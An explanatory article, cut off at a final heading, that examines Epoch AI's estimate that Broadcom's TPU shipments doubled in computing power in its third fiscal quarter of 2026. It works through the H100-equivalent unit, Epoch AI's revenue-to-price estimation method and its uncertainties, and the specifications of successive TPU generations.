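# Epoch AI's estimate that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in computing power in the third quarter of 2026

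## What Epoch AI reported, and the terms needed to read it

Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are chips that Google designs for developing and running artificial intelligence. Outside partners, chiefly the American chip company Broadcom, turn Google's designs into finished products. Neither Google nor Broadcom publishes how many TPUs Broadcom delivers. In November 2026, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter, and that the shipments' combined computing power doubled to about 2 million H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Computing power grew faster than the chip count because the mix shifted toward more powerful chips.

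"Third quarter" here means Broadcom's third fiscal quarter, which covered the three months to August 2 (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, places the doubling between Broadcom's second and third fiscal quarters (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). It also links to the estimate, which must therefore have appeared that day or earlier. So the 800,000 chips are those shipped from early May to August 2, and the estimate compares them with shipments in the previous three months.

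Epoch AI's public database shows sales by calendar quarter, so its total for July to September 2026 may not be 800,000. To convert Broadcom's fiscal quarters to calendar quarters, Epoch AI assumes that Broadcom sells chips at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter and assigns them to calendar quarters by date. July to September 2026 includes about one month of Broadcom's third fiscal quarter and two months of its fourth.

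### Google's chip and Broadcom's part in it

Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called tensors, and a TPU is built around circuits for this multiplication. According to The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (2026), Google began developing the chips more than a decade ago to handle its own growing computing needs more efficiently, and saw their potential for AI later. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, now uses TPUs for both training (producing a model from data) and inference (running the finished model). Google's outside customers for TPUs include Apple, Meta, Oracle and the AI developer Anthropic, so Broadcom's shipments in a quarter are a poor guide to how much computing power Google added for its own use.

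In the methodology for its chip data, Epoch AI describes how Google and Broadcom divide the work. Google decides the high-level architecture, meaning which units the chip contains and how they work together. Broadcom does the physical design, which turns the architecture into a layout of transistors and wiring that a factory can produce. Broadcom also handles supply and orders the chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates them. Google then buys the TPUs from Broadcom.

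That purchase makes an outside estimate possible because Broadcom reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI works back from the revenue to a number of chips, using estimated prices and an estimated mix of chip generations.

Broadcom does similar work for other companies and calls any such custom AI chip an "XPU". It has confirmed six major XPU customers, of which Google is the longest-standing, with seven generations of jointly designed TPUs since 2014, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Broadcom disclosed in a securities filing on April 6, 2026 that it had agreed to develop and supply future generations of TPUs, according to Verdict's *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic* (2026). Google also develops some TPUs with a second partner, MediaTek of Taiwan, and an estimate of Broadcom's shipments excludes those chips.

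### Who Epoch AI is, and why it counts chips

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that gathers data on the inputs to AI, the abilities of AI systems and their effects on the economy. According to its *Making sense of AI*, it began in 2021 as a group of volunteers compiling information on hundreds of machine-learning models, and became a formal organization after the success of a 2022 paper on how much computation developers use to train such models.

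Epoch AI extends that work by counting chips. The stock of AI chips, and how fast it grows, limits how much research AI developers can do, how large a model they can train and how many people they can serve. Epoch AI gives this as its reason for tracking sales, and adds that it is not trying to do financial analysis. An investor might care most about Broadcom's revenue or profit per chip, whereas Epoch AI uses revenue as evidence to estimate computing power.

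The chip sales database went public on January 8, 2026, covering Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The world's AI computing capacity was then more than 15 million H100e by its estimate, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The 2 million H100e that Broadcom shipped in TPUs in the three months between May and August would be about 13% of that total.

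Epoch AI's researchers find that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months, and Bogaart and colleagues name Broadcom's TPUs as one contributor. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in a third of that time, which is fast even for AI hardware. The comparison is rough, though, because the nine-month figure is a trend over more than two years, while the TPU figure is a single change between two quarters.

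Epoch AI gets most of its money from grants and donations, but its *Support us* page also discloses funding from, and contracts with, large AI companies such as Google, whose chips are the subject of this estimate. This is only a weak reason to distrust the number, because Epoch AI publishes its TPU method and code, and anyone who doubts an assumption can change it and rerun the calculation.

### The H100-equivalent

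Adding up chips of different generations tells a reader little, since a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. The H100-equivalent solves this by converting every chip into a common unit. Nvidia's H100 serves as the unit because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and Epoch AI considers a familiar chip easier to grasp than a raw count of operations per second. The formula is:

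H100e = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak dense 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

For a shipment that mixes several generations, one applies the formula to each generation and adds the results.

"Peak" means the highest speed in the manufacturer's specification. "8-bit" means that each number is stored in eight binary digits. Such numbers are less precise than longer ones, but a chip can process them faster. Epoch AI believes the major laboratories now widely use 8-bit formats in training as well as inference.

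"Dense" means without sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip part of the arithmetic when a network's numbers contain zeros in a regular pattern. Nvidia explains in its description of the H100's architecture that sparsity doubles the speed of standard operations. In its datasheet, Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the main version of the H100, with an asterisk because that speed depends on sparsity. On dense arithmetic, the chip performs half as many, or 1,979 trillion per second.

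For example, Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists a peak of 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each Ironwood chip, the seventh generation of TPU (also known as TPU v7). Dividing 4,614 by the H100's 1,979 gives 2.33, so one Ironwood counts as about 2.3 H100e. Dividing by the asterisked 3,958 instead would give 1.17, which would make Ironwood seem only slightly faster than a chip Nvidia launched in 2022.

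The ratio is the same with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers. Ironwood's 16-bit peak is 2,307 trillion operations per second and the H100's dense peak is about 990 trillion, which again gives 2.33. The unit has weaknesses as a guide to how fast chips run in practice, because it is based entirely on published specifications.

### The quarter before, and what the doubling consists of

We can calculate the previous quarter's figures from the two growth rates. If 800,000 chips is 65% more than before, the previous quarter's shipments were 800,000 ÷ 1.65, or about 485,000 chips, and if 2 million H100e is double, their computing power was about 1 million H100e. Dividing computing power by the number of chips gives the average computing power per TPU in each quarter.

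| | February to early May 2026 (implied) | May to early August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs shipped by Broadcom | about 485,000 | about 800,000 | +65% |
| Computing power | about 1 million H100e | about 2 million H100e | +100% |
| Average per chip (implied) | about 2.1 H100e | about 2.5 H100e | +21% |

As the last row helps show, most of the doubling in computing power came from shipping more chips. Josh You's summary of the finding describes the doubling as "driven by a shift to more powerful chips", which, taken alone, could be misread as saying that stronger chips account for most of it. Computing power grew by a factor of 2, which is 1.65 (more chips) times 1.21 (stronger chips). If the average TPU had stayed as strong as it was in the spring, the computing power shipped would still have grown by 65%, to about 1.65 million H100e. The shift to stronger chips raised that to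 2 million. On a logarithmic scale, where growth factors add up, the larger number of chips accounts for about 72% of the increase and the stronger chips for about 28%.

An average of 2.5 H100e is also slightly more than a single Ironwood provides. Reaching 2 million H100e would take about 858,000 Ironwoods, but the estimate is only 800,000 chips. On their own, these numbers are weak evidence that Broadcom was already shipping something stronger than Ironwood, because they are rounded. A total of 1.95 million H100e from 850,000 chips would fit the same description and average just under 2.3, which is less than one Ironwood provides. The previous quarter's figure is also imprecise. "About 65%" could mean anything from 60% to 70%, which implies between 470,000 and 500,000 chips.

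### An estimate, and of chips shipped

Rounding accounts for only a small part of the uncertainty in the figure of 800,000, which is Epoch AI's inference and has not been confirmed by Google or Broadcom. Epoch AI reports 90% confidence intervals, ranges that have a 90% chance of containing the true value according to its model. Most of the intervals in its chip database run from about the central estimate divided by 1.5 to the central estimate multiplied by 1.5. For 800,000 chips, that would be a range of roughly 530,000 to 1.2 million. The lower end is not far above the previous quarter's 485,000.

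It is reasonable to trust the growth estimate of "about 65% more" somewhat further than the figure of "roughly 800,000", because many of the possible errors would affect both quarters in the same direction. If Epoch AI has set the price of a given TPU too high, for instance, it has undercounted that chip in both quarters, and much of the error cancels when one quarter is divided by the other. Errors that differ between the quarters would distort the growth rate more, above all a wrong guess about when Broadcom switched from one TPU generation to the next.

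The count can also include chips that are not yet running, because Epoch AI tries to track chips that suppliers have delivered and that are ready to install. In its TPU methodology, Epoch AI instead describes the estimates as chips that Broadcom has manufactured, but "delivered" is probably closer, since the count starts from Broadcom's sales revenue. A TPU still needs a server, a network connection, a building and a power supply before it can do any work, so some of the chips in the May-to-August figure may have sat unused for weeks or months.

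## How Epoch AI estimates TPU shipments from Broadcom's revenue

Before it estimated TPU shipments from Broadcom's revenue, Epoch AI made a rougher estimate from the work of two semiconductor research firms. TechInsights had estimated TPU production from the revenue of Broadcom and memory sellers, and Epoch AI matched those volumes to the release dates of each TPU generation. SemiAnalysis had reported that by September 2024 Google was running "millions" of TPUs in data centers that drew more than one gigawatt of power. If the whole fleet did as much computation per watt as a TPU v4, it had the computing power of about 650,000 H100s.

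The chip sales database of January 2026 replaced that single total with a count for each TPU generation in each quarter. In a table that Epoch AI generated on January 28, 2026, the TPU rows through September 2024 add up to about 652,000 H100e, almost exactly the older figure. The methods differ too much to expect such a close match. The older figure uses 16-bit speeds and covers every TPU Google was running, while the table uses 8-bit speeds and starts in late 2022. Both figures also rely on Broadcom's revenue, so they aren't independent.

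The newer method comes down to two lines of arithmetic:

TPU spending = Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue × XPU share − other customers' XPU purchases

number of TPUs = TPU spending ÷ average price per TPU

Broadcom publishes only the AI semiconductor revenue. Epoch AI has to estimate everything else.

### From AI revenue to spending on TPUs

Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue combines XPUs with the networking products that connect chips. Broadcom's executives have said on earnings calls that XPUs make up roughly 65–70% of this revenue. The total was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates XPU revenue of $8 to $8.5 billion for that year.

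Google and Meta were Broadcom's two main XPU customers in 2024. Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom that year, which it disclosed because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Subtracting that amount from Broadcom's XPU revenue leaves $7 to $7.5 billion for TPUs. Some of Meta's money may have gone to products other than XPUs, in which case Google spent more than this, though less than $1 billion more.

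For fiscal 2025 Epoch AI had no such convenient number to subtract. Broadcom's AI revenue was almost exactly $20 billion, and an XPU share of 65% makes about $13 billion. Epoch AI then estimated Google's part in several ways:

- Google's capital spending rose about 75%, from $52 billion in 2024 to between $91 and $93 billion in 2025. If its spending with Broadcom grew in step, it reached $12 to $13 billion.
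- The bank HSBC expected Google to account for 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026. Other customers' programs were smaller in 2025, so Google's share was probably above 85% that year. At 90%, it would have spent about $12 billion.
- Other analysts' models put the figure between $11 and $13 billion.

The top of these ranges can't be right, because $13 billion would leave no XPU revenue from Meta or any other customer. But even the full range of $11 to $13 billion extends only about 8% either side of its midpoint, so total spending on TPUs in 2024 and 2025 is one of the more certain parts of the estimate.

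The estimate is less certain for 2026. According to Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代* (2026), the XPU share had risen to 73% by Broadcom's third fiscal quarter, above the range Epoch AI had been using. Broadcom had also begun shipping a custom chip for OpenAI, so Epoch AI has another customer's revenue to subtract.

### What Broadcom charges for a TPU

Neither company publishes TPU prices, so Epoch AI estimates what each generation costs Broadcom to produce and then adds a profit margin. The production cost, or bill of materials, has four parts:

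- **The logic die**, the piece of silicon that does the computing. Factories charge by the wafer, a disc that holds many copies of the die, so Epoch AI starts from reported wafer prices and analysts' estimates of the die's size. It also adjusts for yield, the share of dies that work. A bigger die costs more on both counts, because fewer fit on a wafer and each is likelier to contain a defect.
- **High-bandwidth memory**, which Epoch AI prices by multiplying the chip's memory capacity by reported prices for that generation of memory.
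- **Advanced packaging**, the process that joins the die and the memory into one unit. Epoch AI derives this cost from TSMC's packaging revenue and reports of how TSMC divides its capacity among customers.
- **Auxiliary parts**, meaning power delivery, the circuit board, and the assembly and testing of the module.

Epoch AI leaves networking out of the cost, because Broadcom also counts it separately from XPU revenue.

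Memory is the component whose cost is most likely to have changed since then. Epoch AI's profile page for Venkat Somala, who co-authored the database, lists a May 2026 finding that memory makes up 63% of AI chip component costs across the major designers, up from 52% in early 2024. The price table gives one cost range per TPU generation rather than one per quarter. If memory prices rose while Broadcom was still making a given TPU, that chip's actual cost would have risen above its entry in the table.

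The margin is harder to estimate than the cost. Epoch AI uses a gross margin of around 60%, with a plausible range of 50% to 65%, based mostly on remarks on earnings calls. In early 2024 Tan said that custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall margin, then about 75%. During 2025 Broadcom's executives said XPU margins were below the company average and hinted that they were also below the average for its semiconductors, which was in the mid-to-high 60s. The bank UBS estimated 55%. On the earnings call for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, Tan rejected a suggestion of 45–50% and said that AI margins would be fairly consistent with those of Broadcom's other semiconductors. Epoch AI takes this to mean roughly 60–65%.

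Chief executives have a reason to talk up margins to investors, so I would not treat Tan's remarks as proof that UBS is wrong.

 Small differences here matter, because the price is the cost divided by one minus the margin. Take a chip that costs $5,000 to make:

| Gross margin | Price | Chips per $1 billion of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10,000 | 100,000 |
| 60% | $12,500 | 80,000 |
| 65% | about $14,300 | 70,000 |

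If revenue and production cost are held fixed, the chip count is 43% higher at the low end of Epoch AI's margin range than at the high end.

Combining the costs and margins gives these prices:

| TPU generation | Production cost | Price range | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4i | $700–1,100 | $1,700–3,200 | $2,300 |
| v4 | $1,100–1,500 | $2,700–4,500 | $3,400 |
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 |
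| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 |

Outside reports agree well with Epoch AI's price estimates for the older chips. One semiconductor research firm put the v5e at $3,000, the v5p at $6,000 and the v6e at $4,000. But the same firm put Ironwood at $8,000, a third below Epoch AI's median, and at that price the same revenue would mean 50% more chips. Other estimates are closer to Epoch AI's. The news site The Information reported $12,000, and one analyst estimated $13,000. Mint's *Nvidia and Broadcom’s AI chips will go head-to-head. How they compare* (2026) reports that UBS expected an average TPU selling price of $10,500 to $15,000. On balance, the evidence favors an Ironwood price near $12,000, though all of these figures are outsiders' estimates and some may share sources.

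### Which chips Broadcom was making

A v7 costs more than four times as much as a v5e, so Epoch AI also needs to know the production mix, meaning each generation's share of a quarter's output. Google discloses little about the mix, and press reports add little more. Epoch AI therefore relies heavily on conversations with TPU experts and analysts, and warns that the real mix could differ substantially from its estimate.

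The experts' main lesson was that TPU production tends to switch quickly from one generation to the next, in a "one chip at a time" pattern, whereas Nvidia's and AMD's generations overlap for several quarters. In late 2024, for example, production switched from the v5e to the v6e without a long period of making both. Epoch AI applies this pattern separately to the cheaper chips optimized for inference (v4i, v4, v5e, v6e) and the larger ones for training (v5p, v7), since Broadcom produces the two classes in parallel.

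Epoch AI uses Google's announcements to date each changeover. A TPU usually enters production before or around the time Google offers customers a preview, and is in full production by the time Google declares it generally available. The v5e reached meaningful volumes several months before its preview in August 2023.

Epoch AI's written account doesn't always match its published numbers. Epoch AI writes that it assumes roughly constant v5p production through fiscal 2025, but its January table shows v5p shipments falling from about 134,000 in the last quarter of 2024 to 32,000 in the second quarter of 2025, and then disappearing. The code is probably the better guide to what Epoch AI assumed.

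### Fiscal 2024, worked through to a number of chips

The last step is to divide TPU revenue by the average price per chip, weighted by the mix of chips. For example, if 80% of a quarter's chips are priced at $3,000 and 20% at $6,000, the average price is $3,600, and $1 billion of TPU revenue pays for about 278,000 chips.

For fiscal 2024, which ran from about the start of November 2023 to the start of November 2024, the January table allows a check on the whole chain. Adding two-thirds of the last quarter of 2023, the first three quarters of 2024 and one-third of the last quarter gives roughly the following:

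| TPU generation | Chips | Median price | Spending | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | 1.51 million | $2,704 | $4.1 billion | 300,000 H100e |
| v5p | 0.44 million | $6,022 | $2.7 billion | 205,000 H100e |
| v6e | 0.10 million | $4,059 | $0.4 billion | 91,000 H100e |
| Total | 2.05 million | $3,485 (average) | $7.1 billion | 596,000 H100e |

The $7.1 billion falls within the $7 to $7.5 billion range derived from Broadcom's revenue, as it should. The v6e made up about 5% of the chips but 15% of the computing power, so the timing of a new generation strongly affects a total measured in H100e.

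### How wide the ranges are

Nearly every input to this calculation is a range, so Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value for each uncertain input, such as the XPU share, the production costs, the margin and the mix, then calculates the number of chips and repeats this many times. Epoch AI reports the median result, with a 90% confidence interval that leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results.

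For Ironwood, the lowest production cost with a 50% margin would give a price of $9,200, and the highest cost with a 65% margin would give about $15,700. Epoch AI's range is narrower, at $9,800 to $14,700, because a random draw seldom combines an extreme cost with an extreme margin.

The intervals are proportionally widest for a chip that has just entered production. For July to September 2025, Epoch AI's median estimate for the v6e was about 729,000 chips, with an interval of 563,000 to 921,000, so the top was 1.6 times the bottom. For Ironwood, which was just entering production, the median was 51,000 and the interval was 24,000 to 78,000, so the top was 3.3 times the bottom.

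The interval covers only the uncertainty that Epoch AI put into the simulation. The simulation draws margins between 50% and 65%, so it would not reveal the error if the true margin on TPUs were 45%. Finding that error would require comparing the estimate with a count from someone who knows how many TPUs Broadcom shipped.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's revenue-based model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high and 15% too low. The Hopper result is weaker evidence for the model because Epoch AI had raised its Hopper prices slightly after fixing a bug, and without that increase the estimate would have been further above Nvidia's figure. Still, errors of this size give some support to estimating shipments by dividing revenue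 by price.

Epoch AI has less data for its TPU model than for its Nvidia model. Nvidia reports its computing revenue separately from networking and often comments on how sales divide between generations, so Epoch AI doesn't have to guess a supplier's margin or subtract other companies' chips. Epoch AI ranks its Nvidia estimates as the most reliable in the database and those for Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, as the least reliable.

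### From fiscal to calendar quarters

The simulation produces totals for Broadcom's fiscal quarters. Converting them to calendar quarters, assuming a constant shipment rate within each fiscal quarter, changes them noticeably. About 33 days of April to June 2026 fall in the fiscal quarter with 485,000 TPUs and 58 days in the one with 800,000, so the calendar-quarter total would be roughly 690,000 (485,000 × 33/91 + 800,000 × 58/91).

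Converting fiscal quarters to calendar quarters smooths out abrupt changes. A 65% jump between two fiscal quarters becomes two smaller steps, and a quick changeover between chip generations looks more gradual than it was. For instance, the January table shows 96,000 v5e chips shipping in early 2025, even though Epoch AI assumes that v5e production ended with 2024. This is probably a result of the conversion, since Broadcom's fiscal quarter ran from November into February. The smoothing doesn't affect the November estimate, which compares fiscal quarters directly.

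### The revision of January 2026

Epoch AI changed the TPU model on January 29, three weeks after the database went public, in response to feedback from experts. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the new version has faster changeovers between generations. In this version, the v6e dominates production by the first quarter of 2025, and the v7 begins to replace it in the third quarter. Epoch AI also lowered the top of its margin range from 70% to 65% for the years after fiscal 2023.

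Estimated TPU computing power rose by 36%, while the number of chips rose by only 5.28% and total spending by 2.73%. Spending could hardly move, because Broadcom's revenue fixes it. To see why computing power moved so much more than the number of chips, it helps to work out what $1 million buys at Epoch AI's median prices:

| $1 million spent on | Chips | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| v5e | 370 | 73 H100e |
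| v5p | 166 | 77 H100e |
| v6e | 246 | 229 H100e |
| v7 (Ironwood) | 85 | 199 H100e |

Moving a given sum to the v6e from either the v5e or the v5p triples the computing power. The number of chips falls by a third if the money comes from the v5e and rises by about half if it comes from the v5p. An earlier switch to the v6e therefore raises computing power, while its effects on the chip count partly cancel out. The lower margins then add some chips back, because shifting the midpoint of the margin range from 60% to 57.5% cuts prices by about 6%, which by itself yields about 6% more chips.

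Epoch AI's H100e totals are sometimes more reliable than its chip counts. In the table, the same money buys 65% fewer chips after the changeover from the v6e to Ironwood, but only 13% less computing power. A wrong date for that changeover would therefore cause a large error in the number of chips but only a small one in the H100e total.

### The Trainium2 correction

The database had a much larger error in its count of Trainium2, a chip Amazon designs for its own data centers. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that about 2.5 million had shipped by the end of 2025. On February 5 Amazon announced that it had "1.4 million chips landed", and on March 23 Epoch AI cut its estimate to match. The original estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure.

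*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains the estimate. The researchers used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate that two large data centers built for Anthropic held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. They judged that this was about half of all Trainium2 chips, which gave a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. The two sites actually held most of the total. Morgan Stanley had used TSMC's packaging capacity to forecast that only 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips would be produced in 2025, but the researchers had considered this forecast and thought it too low.

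The mistake is weak evidence about the TPU arithmetic, because Epoch AI used no revenue figure in its Trainium2 estimate, so an assumed share of one-half could double the total unchecked. Broadcom's revenue limits the TPU estimate. Epoch AI could overcount TPUs by a factor of 1.8 only if it also got their average price, or the total spent on them, wrong by a similar factor.

The Trainium2 error is more worrying as evidence about Epoch AI's confidence in its own judgment. In a note to its January table, Epoch AI said it was "relatively confident" that there were more than 2 million Trainium2 chips, but the true figure was well below that. Its estimate of the TPU production mix also relies on expert judgment, and Google has never published a count that could reveal an error in it, as Amazon did for Trainium2.

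### Changes before the November estimate

At the start of June 2026, the latest entry in the changelog was the Trainium2 correction. Epoch AI's online methodology in July still had no price for any TPU newer than Ironwood.

But Toyo Keizai reported that Broadcom began shipping a newer chip, the TPU 8i, in volume during the quarter that ended on August 2. To count that quarter's chips, Epoch AI must have added at least a price for the 8i and its share of production.

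Epoch AI published the estimate, by Venkat Somala and Josh You, on November 4, 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives November 24 as the date of the sales database's latest update. The price of the 8i matters more than any other new input because it determines both the estimated number of chips behind Broadcom's summer revenue and their total computing power.

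## TPU generations and Broadcom's AI sales up to spring 2026

Broadcom began shipping the TPU 8i in volume only in the summer quarter, so shipments in the February-to-May quarter, the baseline for Epoch AI's November comparison, consisted of older chips. Those shipments may also have been unusually low, which could make fairly ordinary growth look like a surge.

### Five types of TPU

Broadcom shipped five main types of TPU between late 2023 and August 2026:

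| TPU | Main purpose | Peak 8-bit operations per second | H100e per chip | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | Low-cost inference | 394 trillion | 0.20 | Early 2023 to late 2024 |
| v5p | Training | 917 trillion | 0.46 | Late 2023 to 2025 |
| v6e (Trillium) | Low-cost inference, some training | 1,836 trillion | 0.93 | From late 2024 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | Training and inference | 4,614 trillion | 2.33 | From the second half of 2025 |
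| 8i | Inference | about 10,100 trillion (inferred) | about 5.1 | In volume from May–July 2026 |

Some of these speeds are calculated from other figures. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* gives 8.22 exaflops (8.22 million trillion operations per second) of 8-bit computing for a v5p pod, a cluster of 8,960 linked chips. That is 917 trillion operations per second per chip. For the v5e and v6e, the table doubles the 16-bit speeds, using 197 trillion for the v5e from Google's *TPU history report* and 918 trillion for the v6e from Google Cloud's documentation. The v5p and Ironwood both run 8-bit arithmetic at twice their 16-bit speed, and the doubled figures match the H100e values that Epoch AI uses.

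Epoch AI sorts TPUs into inference and training chips, but the categories overlap. Google Cloud recommends the v6e for training and fine-tuning as well as for serving finished models. The v6e's main limitation is its 32 GB of memory. Ironwood has 192 GB, according to Tom's Hardware, so each chip can hold a much larger part of a model.

### How powerful is the TPU 8i?

When Google announced the 8i in April 2026, it didn't give the chip's 8-bit speed, the one number needed for an H100e calculation. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists the official specifications as 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory, a memory bandwidth of 8,601 GB per second, 384 MB of faster memory on the chip, and a peak of 10.1 petaflops (10,100 trillion operations per second) with 4-bit numbers.

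Google rates an 8i pod, which has 1,152 chips, at 11.6 exaflops with 8-bit numbers, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. That is about 10,100 trillion operations per second per chip, or 5.1 H100e, and xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8* makes the same inference. If the 8i ran 8-bit arithmetic at half its 4-bit speed, as many chips do, it would be equal to only about 2.6 H100e, slightly more than Ironwood.

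The 8i's 8-bit speed would then equal its 4-bit speed. This is already true of Ironwood, which has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic and processes 4-bit numbers at its 8-bit speed. Gupta and Mugazambi also say that the 8t, the training chip of the same generation, has native 4-bit arithmetic that doubles throughput, but they mention nothing similar for the 8i. So 5.1 H100e is the more likely value. The pod rating may still be mislabeled, since multiplying the 4-bit peak by 1,152 also gives 11.6 exaflops.

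On paper, one 8i equals about 2.2 Ironwoods. Its advantage for inference may be smaller, because a chip generating text has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, and memory speed often limits how fast it can work. The 8i's memory bandwidth is only 17% higher than Ironwood's. Its on-chip memory is three times as large, which partly compensates, but H100e doesn't measure memory. A shift to the 8i could therefore raise the H100e total by more than it raises the amount of inference Google can run.

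The sources conflict on who supplies the 8i. At launch, heise online named MediaTek as the reported lead on the chip. Later evidence points to Broadcom. Toyo Keizai describes Broadcom as shipping the 8i to Google, and Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028* says Broadcom designed the chip.

In November 2026, months after those shipments began, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed the 8i as "coming soon" for cloud customers. Dating the chip's production from the day customers could rent it would therefore exclude it from the May-to-August quarter.

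### Why production switches quickly

The most likely reason TPU production switches so quickly from one generation to the next is that Google has been both the chip's designer and its main buyer, though Epoch AI doesn't explain the speed in its methodology. Google can stop ordering an old chip when a new one appears, whereas some of Nvidia's many customers will still want more of the older one. Google also has to support only a few production inference workloads, as xpu.pub points out, and Gupta and Mugazambi write that code that runs on Ironwood will also run on the eighth generation.

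This reason gets weaker as other companies buy TPUs directly. Broadcom shipped large volumes of Ironwood to Anthropic and Google in the same quarter it started shipping the 8i, so the next changeover may be slower than earlier ones.

A quick switch to a newer chip makes computing power grow much faster than the number of chips. If a production line making 100,000 chips a quarter changed from the v6e to Ironwood, its quarterly output would rise from 93,000 to 233,000 H100e with no change in the chip count. In practice the count would probably fall, because an Ironwood costs about three times as much as a v6e. At Epoch AI's median prices, a buyer who doubled its spending during a complete switch would get roughly 30% fewer chips and 70% more computing power.

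Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, described the same trend on the company's June 2026 earnings call, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Each new chip uses more power and sells for more, so a gigawatt of data center capacity needs fewer chips, but Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt stays fairly stable.

Epoch AI's own estimates show how large the effect can be. The first row below comes from Epoch AI's January table, and the other two come from the November estimate:

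| Period | TPUs shipped | Computing power | Average per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | about 780,000 | about 0.8 million H100e | 1.0 H100e |
| February to early May 2026 | about 485,000 | about 1 million H100e | 2.1 H100e |
| May to early August 2026 | about 800,000 | about 2 million H100e | 2.5 H100e |

Between the first two periods, the number of chips fell by 38%, but computing power rose by about a quarter because Ironwood had replaced most of the v6e production. The number of chips then rose by 65%, which only returned it to roughly its level of the previous summer.

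Over the ten months or so, computing power grew about 2.5-fold. That is somewhat faster than the worldwide trend of 2.5-fold a year, but much slower than doubling in three months. The comparison is rough, since Epoch AI's 2025 figures also have wide ranges and it may have revised them after January. Still, I think it's the most useful context for the November finding, because it shows that growth was slow while production moved to Ironwood and that the summer quarter made up for it.

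These jumps are likely to become more frequent. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Google used to roughly alternate between inference and training chips but is now making one of each in a single year. Peddie (2026), in *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI*, says Google previously released one TPU every two years and reports that its infrastructure chief, Amin Vahdat, expects the pace to increase further. Lin (2026), in *Google outlines AI compute expansion, speeds TPU cycle to 6 months*, says the new interval is six months. As Google changes chips more often, changes in the number of TPUs become a less reliable measure of changes in computing power.

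### Broadcom's AI revenue, quarter by quarter

Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue rose in every quarter of this period, including the ones in which the number of TPUs probably fell:

| Fiscal quarter | Approximate months | AI semiconductor revenue | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | November 2024 to January 2025 | $4.1 billion | |
| Q2 2025 | February to April 2025 | $4.4 billion | +7% |
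| Q3 2025 | May to July 2025 | $5.2 billion | +18% |
| Q4 2025 | August to October 2025 | $6.5 billion | +25% |
| Q1 2026 | November 2025 to January 2026 | $8.4 billion | +29% |
| Q2 2026 | February to early May 2026 | $10.8 billion | +29% |

The 2025 figures follow from the year-on-year growth rates that Broadcom gave in 2026, including those Tan cites in Financial Express' *UBS stays bullish on Broadcom’s AI story*. The 2025 figures add up to $20.2 billion, which agrees with the about $20 billion that Epoch AI uses for that year.

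Broadcom has stated the XPU share of AI revenue for only some quarters. It was 65% in the third quarter of fiscal 2025, which makes XPU revenue about $3.4 billion. On the June 2026 call, Tan said networking was almost 40% of AI revenue in the second quarter. That leaves just over 60% for XPUs, or about $6.5 billion.

This share is below the 65–70% range in Epoch AI's methodology, and using the midpoint of that range would have overstated XPU spending by about 12%. The summer's growth therefore started from a quarter in which networking products made up an unusually large part of Broadcom's AI sales.

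Broadcom took more than $30 billion of new AI orders in the spring quarter, nearly three times what it shipped, so demand didn't limit its shipments. Its inventory also rose from 68 to 86 days' worth, which the company attributed to the growth it expected in the second half of the year. If TPUs made up much of that stock, Broadcom produced some of the summer's chips in the spring, and production grew more smoothly than shipments. Broadcom doesn't break down its inventory by product, so the size of this effect is unknown.

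The call also offers some support for Epoch AI's assumption of a 50% to 65% margin on TPUs. Kirsten Spears, then Broadcom's chief financial officer, said that TPUs earned lower margins than AI networking products and put the gross margin of the whole semiconductor business at about 70%.

### Did Anthropic order chips or racks?

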